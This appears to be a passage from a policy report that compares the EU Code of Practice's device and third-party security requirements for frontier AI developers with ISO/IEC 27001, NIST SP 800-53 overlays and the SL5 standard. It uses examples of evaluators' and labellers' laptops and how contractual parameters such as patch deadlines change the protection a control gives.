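The fourth row is the easiest to get wrong. If B requires everything in A, and C overlaps with B, the overlap may lie entirely in the part of B that A lacks, so A and C may share no requirements. Even the safe rows hold only if both mappings use the same rationale. A mapping based on equal wording can't be chained with one based on equal effect.

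Chains of supportive relationships are just as unreliable. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. A bare crosswalk is even less reliable because it doesn't specify the relationships needed to check the chain.

Mapping a requirement to a control family can hide a gap when the requirement concerns a single control. Suppose the developer requires an alert whenever a laptop's EDR stops recording. A hurried mapper links this to the AU (audit and accountability) family, sees that several AU controls map to A.8.15, and marks the requirement as covered. A mapper who linked it to AU-5 would have found "None" listed as the match and noticed the gap.

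Readers of large AI crosswalks can make a related error by treating controls as equivalent because they are listed against the same vulnerability. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, connects 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ISO's. Someone worried about a particular vulnerability can quickly find the relevant controls in each framework, but one control might prevent the attack while another detects it. The developer can use such a crosswalk to decide which controls to read, and should then compare each of its own rules directly with the ISO control that the evaluation firm applies.

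### How to build an overlay

An overlay keeps the catalogue's controls and numbering but adapts their requirements to a particular kind of system, so a supplier that already uses SP 800-53 can easily see what is new. The alternative is a separate catalogue, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2026), which has 247 objectives.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified" sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline. A baseline is a ready-made selection of controls. SP 800-53B, the companion to the catalogue, contains a low, a moderate and a high security baseline, and an organisation picks one according to how much harm a failure would do. For the evaluation firm's 20 laptops, the developer might then proceed as follows:

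1. **Choose a baseline.** It picks the moderate one, which already includes AC-19, access control for mobile devices, and CM-7(5), which lets only approved software run.
2. **Add controls.** The laptops reach an unreleased model, so it adds SC-7(10), on preventing anyone from taking information out. The moderate baseline does not include this control.
3. **Fix the open parameters.** Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill. CM-7(5) requires a regular review of the list of approved software and leaves the frequency blank. The developer enters "every six months", to match the EU Code. SC-7(10) requires tests of whether information can leak out, again with a blank for the frequency, and the developer enters "every three months".
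4. **Add guidance.** The developer explains that EDR on these laptops must not record the inputs and outputs of the evaluator's tests without the evaluator's written permission.

The third step does the most to make an overlay enforceable. Without it, a supplier could fill in the blanks itself, review its software list every five years, and still claim to apply CM-7(5).

NIST's overlays are voluntary, and organisations may adopt them in whole or in part, but a contract can require them. The defence framework under section 1513 could well take the form of an overlay too.

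### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST started the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project in 2025 and plans to cover five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In January 2026, it issued an annotated outline of the volume on predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data (NIST, 2026). The outline's two examples are a model that predicts when equipment will fail and a model that screens job applicants.

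The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short, because it needs to contain only what AI changes, but it also means that nobody can use the overlay alone. Some entries are enhancements listed without their base control, because the outline assumes that the organisation already applies that control to its ordinary IT systems. The evaluation firm has an ISO certificate but no SP 800-53 programme, so it may not have the controls that the overlay assumes. NIST asked for comments on the baseline assumption and intends to revisit it.

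NIST worked out eleven controls as samples, five of which belong to the moderate baseline. Every sample adds guidance, none rewrites the text of a control, and only one, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, sets a value for an open parameter. For that control, NIST recommends scanning when a system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". Each organization must still choose the interval, so this draft is some way from "fully-specified". A developer that wants its suppliers to scan every week would still have to write that in the contract.

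The guidance on AC-6, least privilege, is more useful for laptops. Least privilege means giving everyone only the access they need, and NIST extends this to AI agents and other software that acts for a person. NIST suggests separate, unshared identities for the systems that train, run and monitor a model. A coding agent that works under an engineer's account has no separate identity, so its actions are hard to tell from the engineer's in the logs.

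Devices are hardly mentioned otherwise. NIST lists several dozen more controls that it might include, such as automatic voltage control, but the list omits AC-19 and IA-3, which covers identifying devices before they connect. Some of the listed controls, such as configuration settings and protection against malicious code, would apply to laptops as well as servers. The other laptop rules come from the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes is in place. That assumption is reasonable for one company with one IT department, but in multi-party development it leaves unclear whose baseline covers the evaluator's or the labeller's machine. NIST similarly expects the methods for threat modelling, the work of listing how someone might attack a system, to be consistent whether the organisation or an outside vendor develops the AI, but a customer often cannot check that they are.

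NIST's treatment of SC-7(10) shows how much an overlay depends on the kind of system it was written for. The outline applies the control when a model is in use or under maintenance, and assumes that a leak may do less damage during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. This seems sensible for a model that predicts pump failures, but it would be close to backwards for a frontier developer, because the EU Code's strictest device rules protect weights before release.

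The planned overlay for AI developers would fit better. NIST (2025) proposes to map SP 800-53 to its guidance on developing AI software securely and to its draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, if it has the resources. This overlay is third in the planned order of four.

The project is running late. NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), still lists the January outline and no later draft.

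Its title reflects a change in terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so NIST renamed COSAiS as COSIS. Either name in a contract refers to the same project, and documents from before the order keep their old wording. The new abbreviation, SI, is confusing here because SP 800-53 already uses it for the System and Information Integrity family. SI-4, for instance, is a control on monitoring systems of any kind.

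NIST chose the overlay's controls by asking which ones would counter each attack in its 2025 list of attacks on AI, and that list is also being revised. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks against AI agents, and will take comments until 18 December. NIST will have to check whether its pairings of attacks and controls still hold.

### The SL5 standard

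*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to much more dangerous attackers, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach the top level of RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029. Contributors include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

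Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) appeared in March 2026. An unofficial web copy shows an update on 4 June under the same version number and lists 43 controls in 10 families. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's text, fill in some of the parameters and add guidance. They have so far included only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. Those requirements are far stricter than NIST's moderate baseline, but version 0.1 does not yet connect to Impact Level 6.

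#### Approved software near the weights

The standard (Thiergart et al.) places model weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of the network with direct access to the protected models. CM-7(5) applies there in its strictest form, so only software that somebody has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run. The standard also bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so an engineer could not open a session there to try out code. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, engineers and AI models may run experimental code that nobody has fully reviewed, but only in a confined environment with few privileges.

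Inside the enclaves, SL5 is much stricter than the EU Code, whose rule on authorised software covers only programs that access the weights. But the Code requires a check at least every six months, while Thiergart and colleagues leave the frequency in SL5's CM-7(5) blank for each organisation to fill in. The two rules therefore intersect in function, and a developer that meets SL5's rule cannot assume that it has met the Code's.

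#### Device authentication for chips

IA-3 requires an organisation to identify certain devices and verify their identity before they connect. The organisation decides which devices the control covers. NIST's discussion of the control mentions devices the organisation does not own, so the developer in the example could specify "every laptop that reaches the unreleased model, whoever owns it".

Where IA-3 leaves a blank for the devices it covers, Thiergart and colleagues enter "AI accelerators within Weight Enclaves", meaning the chips that train and run models. Each chip would hold a secret key from the factory and use it to prove which chip it is and what software it started with. Another chip, or a person about to send it sensitive data, could check this proof without trusting the computer that houses the chip. This is a sound defence against a compromised server, but it does not protect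 laptops. A supplier's claim to apply IA-3 therefore means little until the customer knows which devices the supplier entered.

#### An air-gapped network in secured rooms

The SL5 network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Every device that can reach protected information over the network must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened room built to US government rules for handling intelligence. A Red Zone has no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through a double set of interlocking doors. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

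An ordinary laptop cannot meet these conditions. Thiergart and colleagues forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones in Red Zones, and all equipment must connect by cable, with its wireless parts removed or disabled. An engineer could not log in from home, even on a well-managed company laptop. Remote offices are allowed only if they are also Red Zones, connected by encrypted links. The protected assets also include research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, so much everyday work would have to move into these rooms along with the weights.

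If an attacker gets in anyway, the last barrier is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. This limit is SC-7(10), which NIST's outline reserves for models in use or under maintenance. The standard applies it to training too. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up one terabyte. Copying it out would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, but a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only while the weights are much larger than the data that researchers legitimately need to take out. The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the standard does not allow direct network links between enclaves and large transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

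Outside parties would also have to work differently. The evaluation firm's 20 laptops could not connect to a model on the SL5 network, so the evaluators would work in a Red Zone, under constant escort unless they had passed the highest level of vetting. The 400 labellers could keep their own laptops, but their data would go first to a physically separate staging area. Software there would screen it for attempts to poison or manipulate a model, and people would review at least a sample of what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers, so data from the unmanaged laptops would remain a weakness.

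The developer would also keep most of its own 2,000 laptops for email, accounts and other work with no network path to the protected information. Version 0.1 contains no specific rules for these laptops, so their security would depend on whichever baseline the company had already adopted.

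## Device requirements matched to ISO and NIST controls

The EU Code's recitals note that developers may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover the Code's provisions. Coverage of the Code's eight device requirements varies a good deal. The table pairs each requirement with the closest controls in ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and SP 800-53.

| What the Code requires | Closest in ISO/IEC 27001 | Closest in SP 800-53 | What the match leaves uncovered |
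|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of every copy of the weights | A.5.9, inventory of assets | CM-12, information location | ISO: where each copy is. Both: keeping the list itself secure |
| Alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | A.8.12, data leakage prevention | SI-4(12), automated alerts, with AC-4, AC-20 and SC-7(10) | ISO: the alert. Both: a settled meaning of "unmanaged" |
| 256-bit encryption, with keys on a security chip | A.8.24, use of cryptography | SC-28(1) and SC-28(3), with SC-8(1), SC-12 and SC-13 | ISO: key strength and the chip. SP 800-53: key strength, until the organisation sets it |
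| Limits on sharing, multi-factor authentication, 802.1X | A.8.5, secure authentication, and A.8.20, network security | IA-2, IA-3 and AC-2(9) | ISO: the specific techniques. Both: sharing a device |
| Policies on removable media | A.7.10, storage media | MP-7, media use | Nothing important |
| Regular updates | A.8.8, technical vulnerabilities | SI-2, flaw remediation | A deadline, which the Code lacks too |
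| Approved software only, checked every six months | A.8.19, software installation, and A.8.3, access restriction | CM-7(5), authorised software, and AC-3, access enforcement | The six-month interval |
| EDR, intrusion detection or both | A.8.7, malware protection, and A.8.16, monitoring | SI-4(23), host-based monitoring, with SI-3 | ISO: monitoring on each device. SP 800-53: which devices, until the organisation decides |

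SP 800-53 matches the device requirements more closely than ISO/IEC 27001 does. It has a control for nearly all of them, though often in an enhancement that a company may not have selected, and it usually leaves blank a value that the Code specifies. It has equivalents even for the weights registry and the storage of keys on a chip. ISO/IEC 27001 has only a partial match for the registry and none for storing keys on a chip.

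### The registry of weights

A.5.9 requires an inventory of information and other associated assets, including their owners. A company with copies of its new model's weights on nine servers and a laptop could meet this requirement with one line that lists the weights and names the head of research as their owner, but the Code's registry has to account for all ten copies.

CM-8, the inventory control in SP 800-53, is more detailed but covers only a system's components: its hardware, software and firmware. NIST suggests recording details such as each machine's model, serial number and location. The laptop would appear in this inventory, but the inventory would not show that it held a copy of the weights.

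CM-12 fits much better. It requires an organisation to document where specified information is, which components store and process it, who has access to those components, and any change of location. If the developer specifies "unreleased model weights" as the information, CM-12 covers almost all of the Code's registry. It also covers machines that process the weights without storing them, which the registry does not. An enhancement, CM-12(1), adds automated tools that search for the information, which helps because people who copy a file for a quick test may forget to report it.

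The Code also requires the registry to be secure, since a list of every copy of the weights would be very useful to a thief. CM-12 does not require this, but the developer can make up for the omission by treating the registry itself as confidential information.

### Copies on unmanaged devices

A.8.12 requires measures against data leakage on systems, networks and other devices that handle sensitive information. A company can choose which measures to use, such as an alert or a rule that blocks large email attachments.

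In SP 800-53, AC-4 governs where information may flow, and SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent people from sending information out, deliberately or by mistake. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, an unofficial mapping, pairs AC-4 with A.8.12 and four other ISO controls. SI-4(12) requires automated alerts to named staff when activities listed by the organisation occur, which neither AC-4 nor SC-7(10) specifically requires. The developer would add "copying weights to an unmanaged device" to its list of activities.

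The developer would then have to define "unmanaged", which the Code leaves open. SP 800-53 offers some support for both possible meanings. AC-20 covers "external systems", where an organisation has no direct control over the safeguards or over checking whether they work. NIST's examples include personal devices and systems that contractors manage. The evaluation firm's 20 laptops are therefore external to the developer, however well the firm looks after them. However, NIST warns in its discussion of CM-8(9) that components may be unmanaged if nobody has assigned them to a system. The firm's laptops presumably belong to one of its systems, so they may count as managed in this sense. A developer that wants the stricter meaning could define an unmanaged device in its contracts as any external system under AC-20.

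### Encryption and keys

A.8.24 requires rules for the effective use of cryptography, including key management. It does not set a key length or specify where keys should be stored. A company whose only rule was to leave each laptop's built-in encryption on its default settings might satisfy an auditor, and on a good laptop those settings might be adequate.

SP 800-53 covers encryption in several controls. SC-28 protects stored information, but its basic form lets the organisation choose confidentiality, integrity or both. A company that chose only integrity would protect its weights against tampering but could leave them readable. SC-28(1) closes this gap by requiring cryptography against both disclosure and modification. SC-8(1) covers information in transit, SC-12 covers key management, and SC-13 has the organisation specify the types of cryptography for each use. None of these controls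 sets a strength, so the organisation would specify the Code's 256 bits under SC-13.

SC-28(3) requires protected storage for cryptographic keys, and NIST gives the Trusted Platform Module chip as an example of a suitable store. The control allows either a hardware-protected store or safeguards that the organisation defines, so a supplier could claim SC-28(3) while keeping its keys in a password-protected file. If the contract specifies the hardware option, the control closely matches the Code. Its wording is arguably better than the Code's because it also fits Apple's Secure Enclave.

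When an outside provider stores encrypted information, such as model weights on a cloud provider's machines, SC-12(6) requires the customer to keep physical control of the keys. The Code has no such requirement. An intruder who got in through the provider could then copy the stored files but would not find the keys there. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the provider's machines need the decrypted weights in memory.

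### Logins, shared accounts and networks

IA-2 requires an organisation to identify each user individually and link that identity to any software acting for them. A coding agent that runs under an engineer's account satisfies this. Enhancement IA-2(1) adds multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, such as an administrator's, and enhancement IA-2(2) adds it for ordinary ones. A supplier may have adopted only the first. A.8.5 requires secure authentication that reflects the company's own access restrictions, so a password alone could be enough for information the company considers unimportant.

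IA-2 applies only to "organizational users". NIST includes contractors and guest researchers among them if the organisation gives them equivalent status to employees. The 400 labellers probably do not have that status at the developer, so a separate control, IA-8, would apply when they log in to the developer's systems.

The discussion of IA-3 lists 802.1X as one way for a device to prove its identity. It also mentions network addresses as a way to identify devices, and the organisation chooses how strong the method should be. An attacker can fake an address far more easily than a cryptographic key, so two companies that both apply IA-3 may have very different protection. A.8.20 requires a company to secure and manage its networks, which may or may not include checking the devices that join them. AC-24 also partly matches the Code's zero trust architecture, because under it an organisation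 applies its access decisions to each request.

Sharing is harder to match because the Code limits the sharing of both devices and accounts, while NIST controls AC-2(9) and IA-2(5) cover only accounts. AC-2(9) allows shared accounts only under conditions that the organisation sets, and NIST advises considering the loss of accountability before permitting them. IA-2(5) requires people to log in individually before they use a shared account. A labeller who lends the family laptop to a teenager breaks neither control, provided that the teenager uses a different account.

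### Removable media

SP 800-53 is stricter on removable media than the Code, which calls only for policies. Its control MP-7 requires an organisation to restrict or prohibit chosen types of media on chosen systems, and bans portable storage devices with no identifiable owner. NIST's examples of restrictions include disabling ports, allowing only approved drives, and putting a cage over a workstation's ports. ISO/IEC 27001 control A.7.10 requires a company to manage storage media from purchase to disposal, in line with how it classifies information.

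Either control would satisfy the Code. In shared work, somebody may also plug the developer's USB drive into a supplier's laptop. AC-20(2) covers this case by restricting the use of an organisation's own portable storage on external systems.

### Patching, and two firms with the same control

A.8.8 requires an organisation to obtain information about vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures. SI-2 is more specific. It requires the organisation to test updates before installing them, and to install security updates within a period it sets, counted from their release.

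The August 2025 release of SP 800-53 still leaves the deadline in SI-2 blank, since NIST's summary of the changes does not list the control's text as revised. NIST (2025) said its focus was the security and reliability of software updates and patches. The release added an enhancement, SI-2(7), and revised the discussion of SI-2.

Suppose two evaluation firms compete for the developer's work. The first sets a deadline of 7 days for installing security updates on its laptops, and the second sets 90. An important update comes out every 30 days, and each firm always installs it on the last permitted day. Criminals begin to exploit one of the flaws 10 days after the update that fixes it comes out.

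| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline under SI-2 | 7 days | 90 days |
| Share of the time with an update missing | 23 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Updates missing at any moment | One at most | Three |
| Days exposed to the criminals | 0 | 80 |

Once the second firm settles into this routine, its laptops are never fully patched. Yet each firm always meets its own deadline and could truthfully tell the developer that it applies SI-2. Each could also hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that includes A.8.8.

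An assessor might object to the 90-day deadline. NIST suggests that it may depend on the severity of the flaw, the sensitivity of the system and current threats, and 90 days would be hard to defend for a serious flaw on a laptop that reaches an unreleased model. But the firm makes this judgement first, and it may know much less than the developer about the model's value to a thief.

The developer can learn more from how long a firm actually takes to fix flaws than from its deadline for fixing them. SI-2(3) requires an organisation to measure this time, starting when it identifies the flaw. A firm with a 30-day deadline that usually finishes in 5 days may be a better choice than one with a 14-day deadline that it often misses.

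The period in SI-2 starts when the update is released, so it also limits how long engineers can hold a new package version before trusting it. With a 7-day deadline and a 3-day hold on new versions, the firm has 4 days left to test and install a security fix.

### Approved software

The Code covers software's access to the weights, while the two nearest controls cover installing software on operational systems (A.8.19) and running it (CM-7(5)). A malicious script can run without being installed in the usual sense, so a company could apply A.8.19 and still miss it. An engineer's laptop also may not count as an "operational system".

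CM-7(5) would stop the script if the organisation applied it in enough detail. An organisation that approves a general tool for running scripts has, in effect, approved whatever the tool runs. NIST therefore suggests controlling software at finer levels, including individual scripts and modules, and checking digital signatures to confirm that a program is genuine. The main weakness of the Code's rule is that malware can pose as an approved tool, and signature checks make this harder.

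CM-7(5) covers more programs than the Code, because it applies to every program on the machine, but it controls only whether a program may run. It does not stop an approved file-transfer program from opening the weights if the user has permission to open them. To prevent that, the developer needs AC-3, which enforces approved access for people and for software acting on their behalf. Open Security Architecture pairs AC-3 with A.8.3, which restricts access to information in line with the company's policy. A.8.3 matches the Code's rule better than A.8.19 does, although neither requires a check every six months.

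On an engineer's laptop, a full allowlist may cause more trouble than it prevents. CM-7(6) is less restrictive and lets users install specified kinds of software, but only in a confined environment with limited privileges. The allowlist can then apply strictly to software allowed to access the model weights.

### Detection

None of the closest controls requires EDR by name. A.8.7 requires protection against malware, backed by user awareness, and ordinary antivirus software would usually be enough. A.8.16 requires a company to monitor its networks, systems and applications for unusual behaviour and evaluate possible incidents. A company that watched its network closely but recorded little on its laptops could reasonably argue that it complied.

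SI-3 is more explicit about laptops, because NIST lists notebook computers among the entry and exit points where malware protection belongs. However, the organisation may scan incoming external files on the endpoint, at the network's edge or both. The nearest match to EDR is SI-4(23), which requires monitoring on the device itself and has blanks for the devices and the monitoring tool. If the developer enters "every laptop that reaches the unreleased model" and "EDR", those entries also settle whether network monitoring alone is enough under the Code and which devices the Code's "all" includes.

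Other enhancements cover the rest of what EDR does. SI-4(7) requires an automated response to suspicious events, and SC-7(20) requires the ability to isolate a component from the others. SI-3(6), a practical addition for a supplier's laptops, requires an organisation to introduce harmless test code and confirm that the software detects it and that the report gets through. The evaluation firm could run this test on its 20 laptops in an afternoon, and the developer would learn more from the result than from a statement that EDR is installed.

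Unlike the Code, SI-4 also requires an organisation to obtain a legal opinion on its monitoring. This seems a sensible precaution before installing monitoring software on a labeller's own machine, given the lawsuit over Mercor's alleged monitoring of its contractors.

### Controls for the device as a whole

Some controls apply to a laptop as a whole rather than to a particular safeguard. The main one in ISO/IEC 27001 is A.8.1, under which information "stored on, processed by or accessible via" user endpoint devices "shall be protected", as quoted in O'Reilly's *8.1 User end point devices (ISO/IEC 27001, A.8.1)*. The quoted sentence doesn't specify how strong the protection must be or whom it must stop.

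The detail is in ISO/IEC 27002, which is guidance. SECURITM's *8.1 User endpoint devices*, which reproduces part of the guidance, lists 15 points for a company's device policy to consider. They touch on all eight of the Code's subjects, at least loosely:

- **Weights and copies:** what class of information a device may handle, and the registration of devices.
- **Encryption and access:** storage encryption, access controls, and rules for connecting to outside networks.
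- **Media, updates and software:** the use of removable devices, with the option of disabling USB ports, required software versions, and limits on installation.
- **Detection:** malware protection and analysis of how users behave.

The remaining points include backups, physical protection, remote wiping and partitioning. Partitioning separates a company's information from everything else on the device, which would suit the labeller with the family laptop. The guidance also recommends considering whether some information is so sensitive that people should access it through a device but not store it there. The evaluation firm's laptops already work this way.

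The list contains no deadlines or key lengths, and its measures are only things to "consider", so a company could consider disabling USB ports, decide against it and still have followed the guidance. O'Reilly adds that employees should receive the device policy and enough training before they use a device, and should know whom to tell if they lose it.

A company may exclude A.8.1 if it justifies the exclusion in its Statement of Applicability, though a firm whose staff all use laptops would struggle to do so. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 8.1*, the statement also records the control's implementation status. That status is worth checking because a control can be listed before it is fully in place.

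Two other ISO controls depend on location. A.6.7 requires security measures to protect information when personnel work remotely, and A.7.9 requires the protection of off-site assets. If an evaluator takes a company laptop home, A.6.7, A.7.9 and A.8.1 all apply to it. This overlap is mostly harmless but adds little, because none of the three controls specifies a technique.

AC-17 and AC-19 are the nearest NIST counterparts. AC-17 covers access through outside networks such as the internet. It requires the organisation to set restrictions and configuration requirements for each type of remote access, and to authorise each type before allowing connections. The developer might define one type for labellers who use the web page and another for evaluators who reach the unreleased model. AC-17 does not require the developer to approve individual laptops. Encrypting the connection does not make an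 infected laptop safe, and NIST notes that encrypted tunnels can make it harder to monitor traffic for malicious code.

AC-19 sets configuration and connection requirements for mobile devices. NIST probably did not intend them to cover laptops, so a contract that relies on AC-19 may not cover laptops either. NIST's examples of mobile devices are smartphones and tablets, the discussion compares mobile devices with "notebook/desktop systems", and SI-4(23) lists notebook computers and mobile devices separately. However, a laptop seems to fit NIST's definition of a mobile device, which is a small computer that one person can easily carry, with its own storage and power source, and designed to work without a physical connection. The same doubt affects AC-19(5), the enhancement on encrypting mobile devices. A developer that includes AC-19 in its overlay should therefore state that it covers laptops.

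AC-19 also applies only to devices that the organisation controls, and NIST refers readers to AC-20 for the rest. The same laptop can therefore fall under different controls for different organisations. The evaluation firm's 20 laptops come under AC-19 for the firm, if AC-19 covers laptops at all, and under AC-20 for the developer. If the developer lent the firm laptops instead, the developer would have to apply AC-19 to them itself.

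### Flexible controls and comparable certificates

SI-2 is one of many controls with blanks for the organization to fill in. The entries below are invented, but the wording of the controls allows the weak ones.

| Control | What the organisation decides | A weak entry | A stronger entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-3 | Which devices must prove their identity | Office printers | Every laptop that reaches the unreleased model |
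| SC-28(3) | How to protect cryptographic keys | A password-protected file | A hardware-protected store |
| SI-4(23) | Which devices to monitor, and how | Servers, with basic logs | Every laptop that reaches the unreleased model, with EDR |
| AC-17(9) | How quickly it can cut off remote access | Five working days | 15 minutes |

There is a good case for leaving such decisions open. A labeller who rates chatbot answers in a browser does not need the same laptop as an evaluator with an unreleased model. A single rule for both would either waste money on the labeller's device or put the model at risk. Fixed values also become outdated and can discourage better ideas. The EU Code (Samwald et al.) includes proportionality and innovation among its principles. Measures should be proportionate to the risk, and a developer's alternative method deserves recognition if it is at least as secure and more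 efficient.

But flexible controls make certificates hard to compare. The firm with the 7-day deadline and the firm with the 90-day deadline may show the developer the same certificate. To tell them apart, the developer and each of the firms' other clients have to ask about every value that matters. A fixed minimum would save all of them this work, which is one advantage of standards such as SL5 that set some of the values themselves.

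A company that sets a 90-day deadline for laptops holding its own secrets bears most of the risk, so it has a reason to choose carefully. If an evaluation firm sets the deadline, it saves itself effort while the developer may lose the model. The argument for flexibility is therefore much stronger within one company than between two. Where a supplier's device can access the developer's model, the developer should set the important values in the contract and let the supplier choose the rest.

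Differences between clients' device requirements can create extra work for suppliers. If one client requires updates within 7 days and another within 14, an evaluation firm can follow the shorter deadline. But if one client requires every update within 7 days and another requires a 10-day hold on new package versions, no single laptop can satisfy both. The firm would have to negotiate an exception for security fixes or keep separate laptops for each client.

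## Third-party requirements matched to ISO and NIST controls

The EU Code's five requirements for outside parties also have counterparts in ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53. Most of these controls let an organisation decide how much to demand of a supplier, so their effect on a supplier's laptops depends heavily on the contract. NIST left all the SP 800-53 controls in the table unchanged in its August 2025 release.

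| What the Code requires | Closest in ISO/IEC 27001 | Closest in SP 800-53 | What the match leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks on contractors who have, or might obtain, access to unreleased weights | A.6.1, screening | PS-3, personnel screening, with PS-2 and PS-7 | ISO: people who work for a supplier. PS-3 alone: people who do not have access yet |
| Evaluators with appropriate security protocols | A.5.19 to A.5.22, on suppliers | SA-9, external system services | Both: what counts as appropriate |
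| A review, at least every six months, of who and what can access the weights | A.5.18, access rights | AC-2, account management, with AC-6(7) | The six-month interval |
| Independent external security reviews, if internal expertise is inadequate | A.5.35, independent review | CA-2(1), independent assessors | Both: a reviewer from outside the company |
| A secure channel for third parties to report security problems | A.6.8, event reporting | RA-5(11), public disclosure programme | ISO: reports from outsiders. SP 800-53: problems other than vulnerabilities, and the channel's own security |

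### Background checks

A.6.1 requires a company to check people's backgrounds before they join its personnel and to keep the checks up to date, in proportion to the risk. A contractor who takes daily instructions from the developer counts as its personnel, so the control applies. The evaluation firm's staff are not the developer's personnel, and although the firm may apply A.6.1 to them itself, it then decides how thorough the checks should be and may base that decision on the risk to its own secrets rather than the developer's.

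PS-3 requires an organisation to screen people before authorising their access to a system, whoever employs them. The Code also covers people who might reasonably obtain access, such as a system administrator. PS-2 requires an organisation to give every position a risk rating and set screening criteria for it, so the developer could rate the administrator's job as high-risk even if the administrator has no access to the weights.

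PS-2 covers only the organisation's own positions. For an outside IT firm or evaluator, the developer needs PS-7, which requires external providers to follow the organisation's personnel security rules and the organisation to monitor their compliance. NIST counts firms that offer "testing or assessment services" among these providers, so PS-7 covers the evaluation firm.

PS-7 also requires a provider to report, within a period the organisation sets, when someone with the organisation's credentials or system privileges leaves or changes jobs. This covers a gap in the Code, whose six-monthly access reviews could miss a departure for months. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* pairs PS-7 with A.5.2 and A.5.4, which cover security roles and management's responsibilities, not A.6.1. The pairing seems right, but none of these ISO controls sets a time limit for reporting departures,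 so the developer should put one in the contract.

### Evaluators' security

ISO/IEC 27001 divides supplier security among four controls. A.5.19 requires a process for managing risks from suppliers. A.5.20 requires the company to agree security requirements with each supplier, according to the type of relationship. A.5.21 addresses risks in the supply chain for information and communication technology. A.5.22 requires the company to monitor suppliers' security practices regularly and manage changes to them.

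SA-9 combines much of this in one control. The organisation must require its providers to meet its security requirements and apply the controls it names. It must also document who oversees the arrangement and monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. SA-9 has a blank for the named controls, where the developer can write its device rules, for example "SI-2 with a 7-day deadline" and "SI-4(23) with EDR on every laptop that reaches the unreleased model". A.5.20 has no such blank, though a contract under it can contain exactly the same rules. A developer that attaches ten pages of requirements and one that attaches a single sentence about "industry-standard security" could therefore both say that they had agreed requirements with the supplier.

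Neither framework defines the "appropriate" protocols that the Code expects of an evaluator. Both give the developer a useful procedure for choosing them, but two developers could follow the same procedure and reach very different answers. Under SA-9, the developer, as the customer, remains responsible for managing the risk, including the risk that someone steals the model through an evaluator's laptop.

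An enhancement, SA-9(4), deals with providers whose interests differ from the customer's. NIST suggests background checks on selected staff, a review of who owns the provider, and unannounced visits to its premises. Such measures clearly suit an evaluator that works for several competing developers, but the visits can cause problems. One developer's inspector may see a competitor's model on a nearby screen. Evaluators are also supposed to be independent, and a client that can inspect them at any time could use that power to pressure them. An inspector whom all the clients accept would be better.

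### Access reviews

AC-2 requires an organisation to review accounts at a frequency it chooses, so the developer can set the Code's six-month interval. The control covers accounts used by software as well as people. However, the review checks whether accounts comply with the rules for managing accounts, while the Code allows access only for people and software that need it. If an evaluator finishes testing in March but stays under contract until December, the account would still comply with those rules, even though the evaluator doesn't need access for those nine months.

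AC-6(7) is a closer match because it requires the organisation to review privileges to confirm that people still need them. A.5.18 covers granting, reviewing, changing and removing access rights under the organisation's own policy, which determines the timing.

Where a group shares an account, AC-2 also requires the organisation to have a process for changing the password or other credentials when somebody leaves the group. Without it, a supplier's former employee could keep using the account, and the log would show nothing unusual.

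### Independent reviews and outside reports

Unlike the Code, A.5.35 requires independent reviews whatever the company's own expertise, at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Neither A.5.35 nor CA-2(1) requires the reviewer to come from outside the company. NIST accepts internal assessors if they are impartial, which includes not assessing their own work and having no conflicting interests. A developer's internal audit team could therefore satisfy both controls but not the Code if it knew too little about protecting models.

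In a small evaluation firm, the only person able to assess the laptops may be the one who set them up. NIST allows for this by letting independent experts check the results. A further enhancement, CA-2(3), lets an organisation rely on someone else's assessment if that assessment meets its requirements. An evaluator with five clients might then go through one assessment a year rather than five, and the clients would probably get a better assessment for the money.

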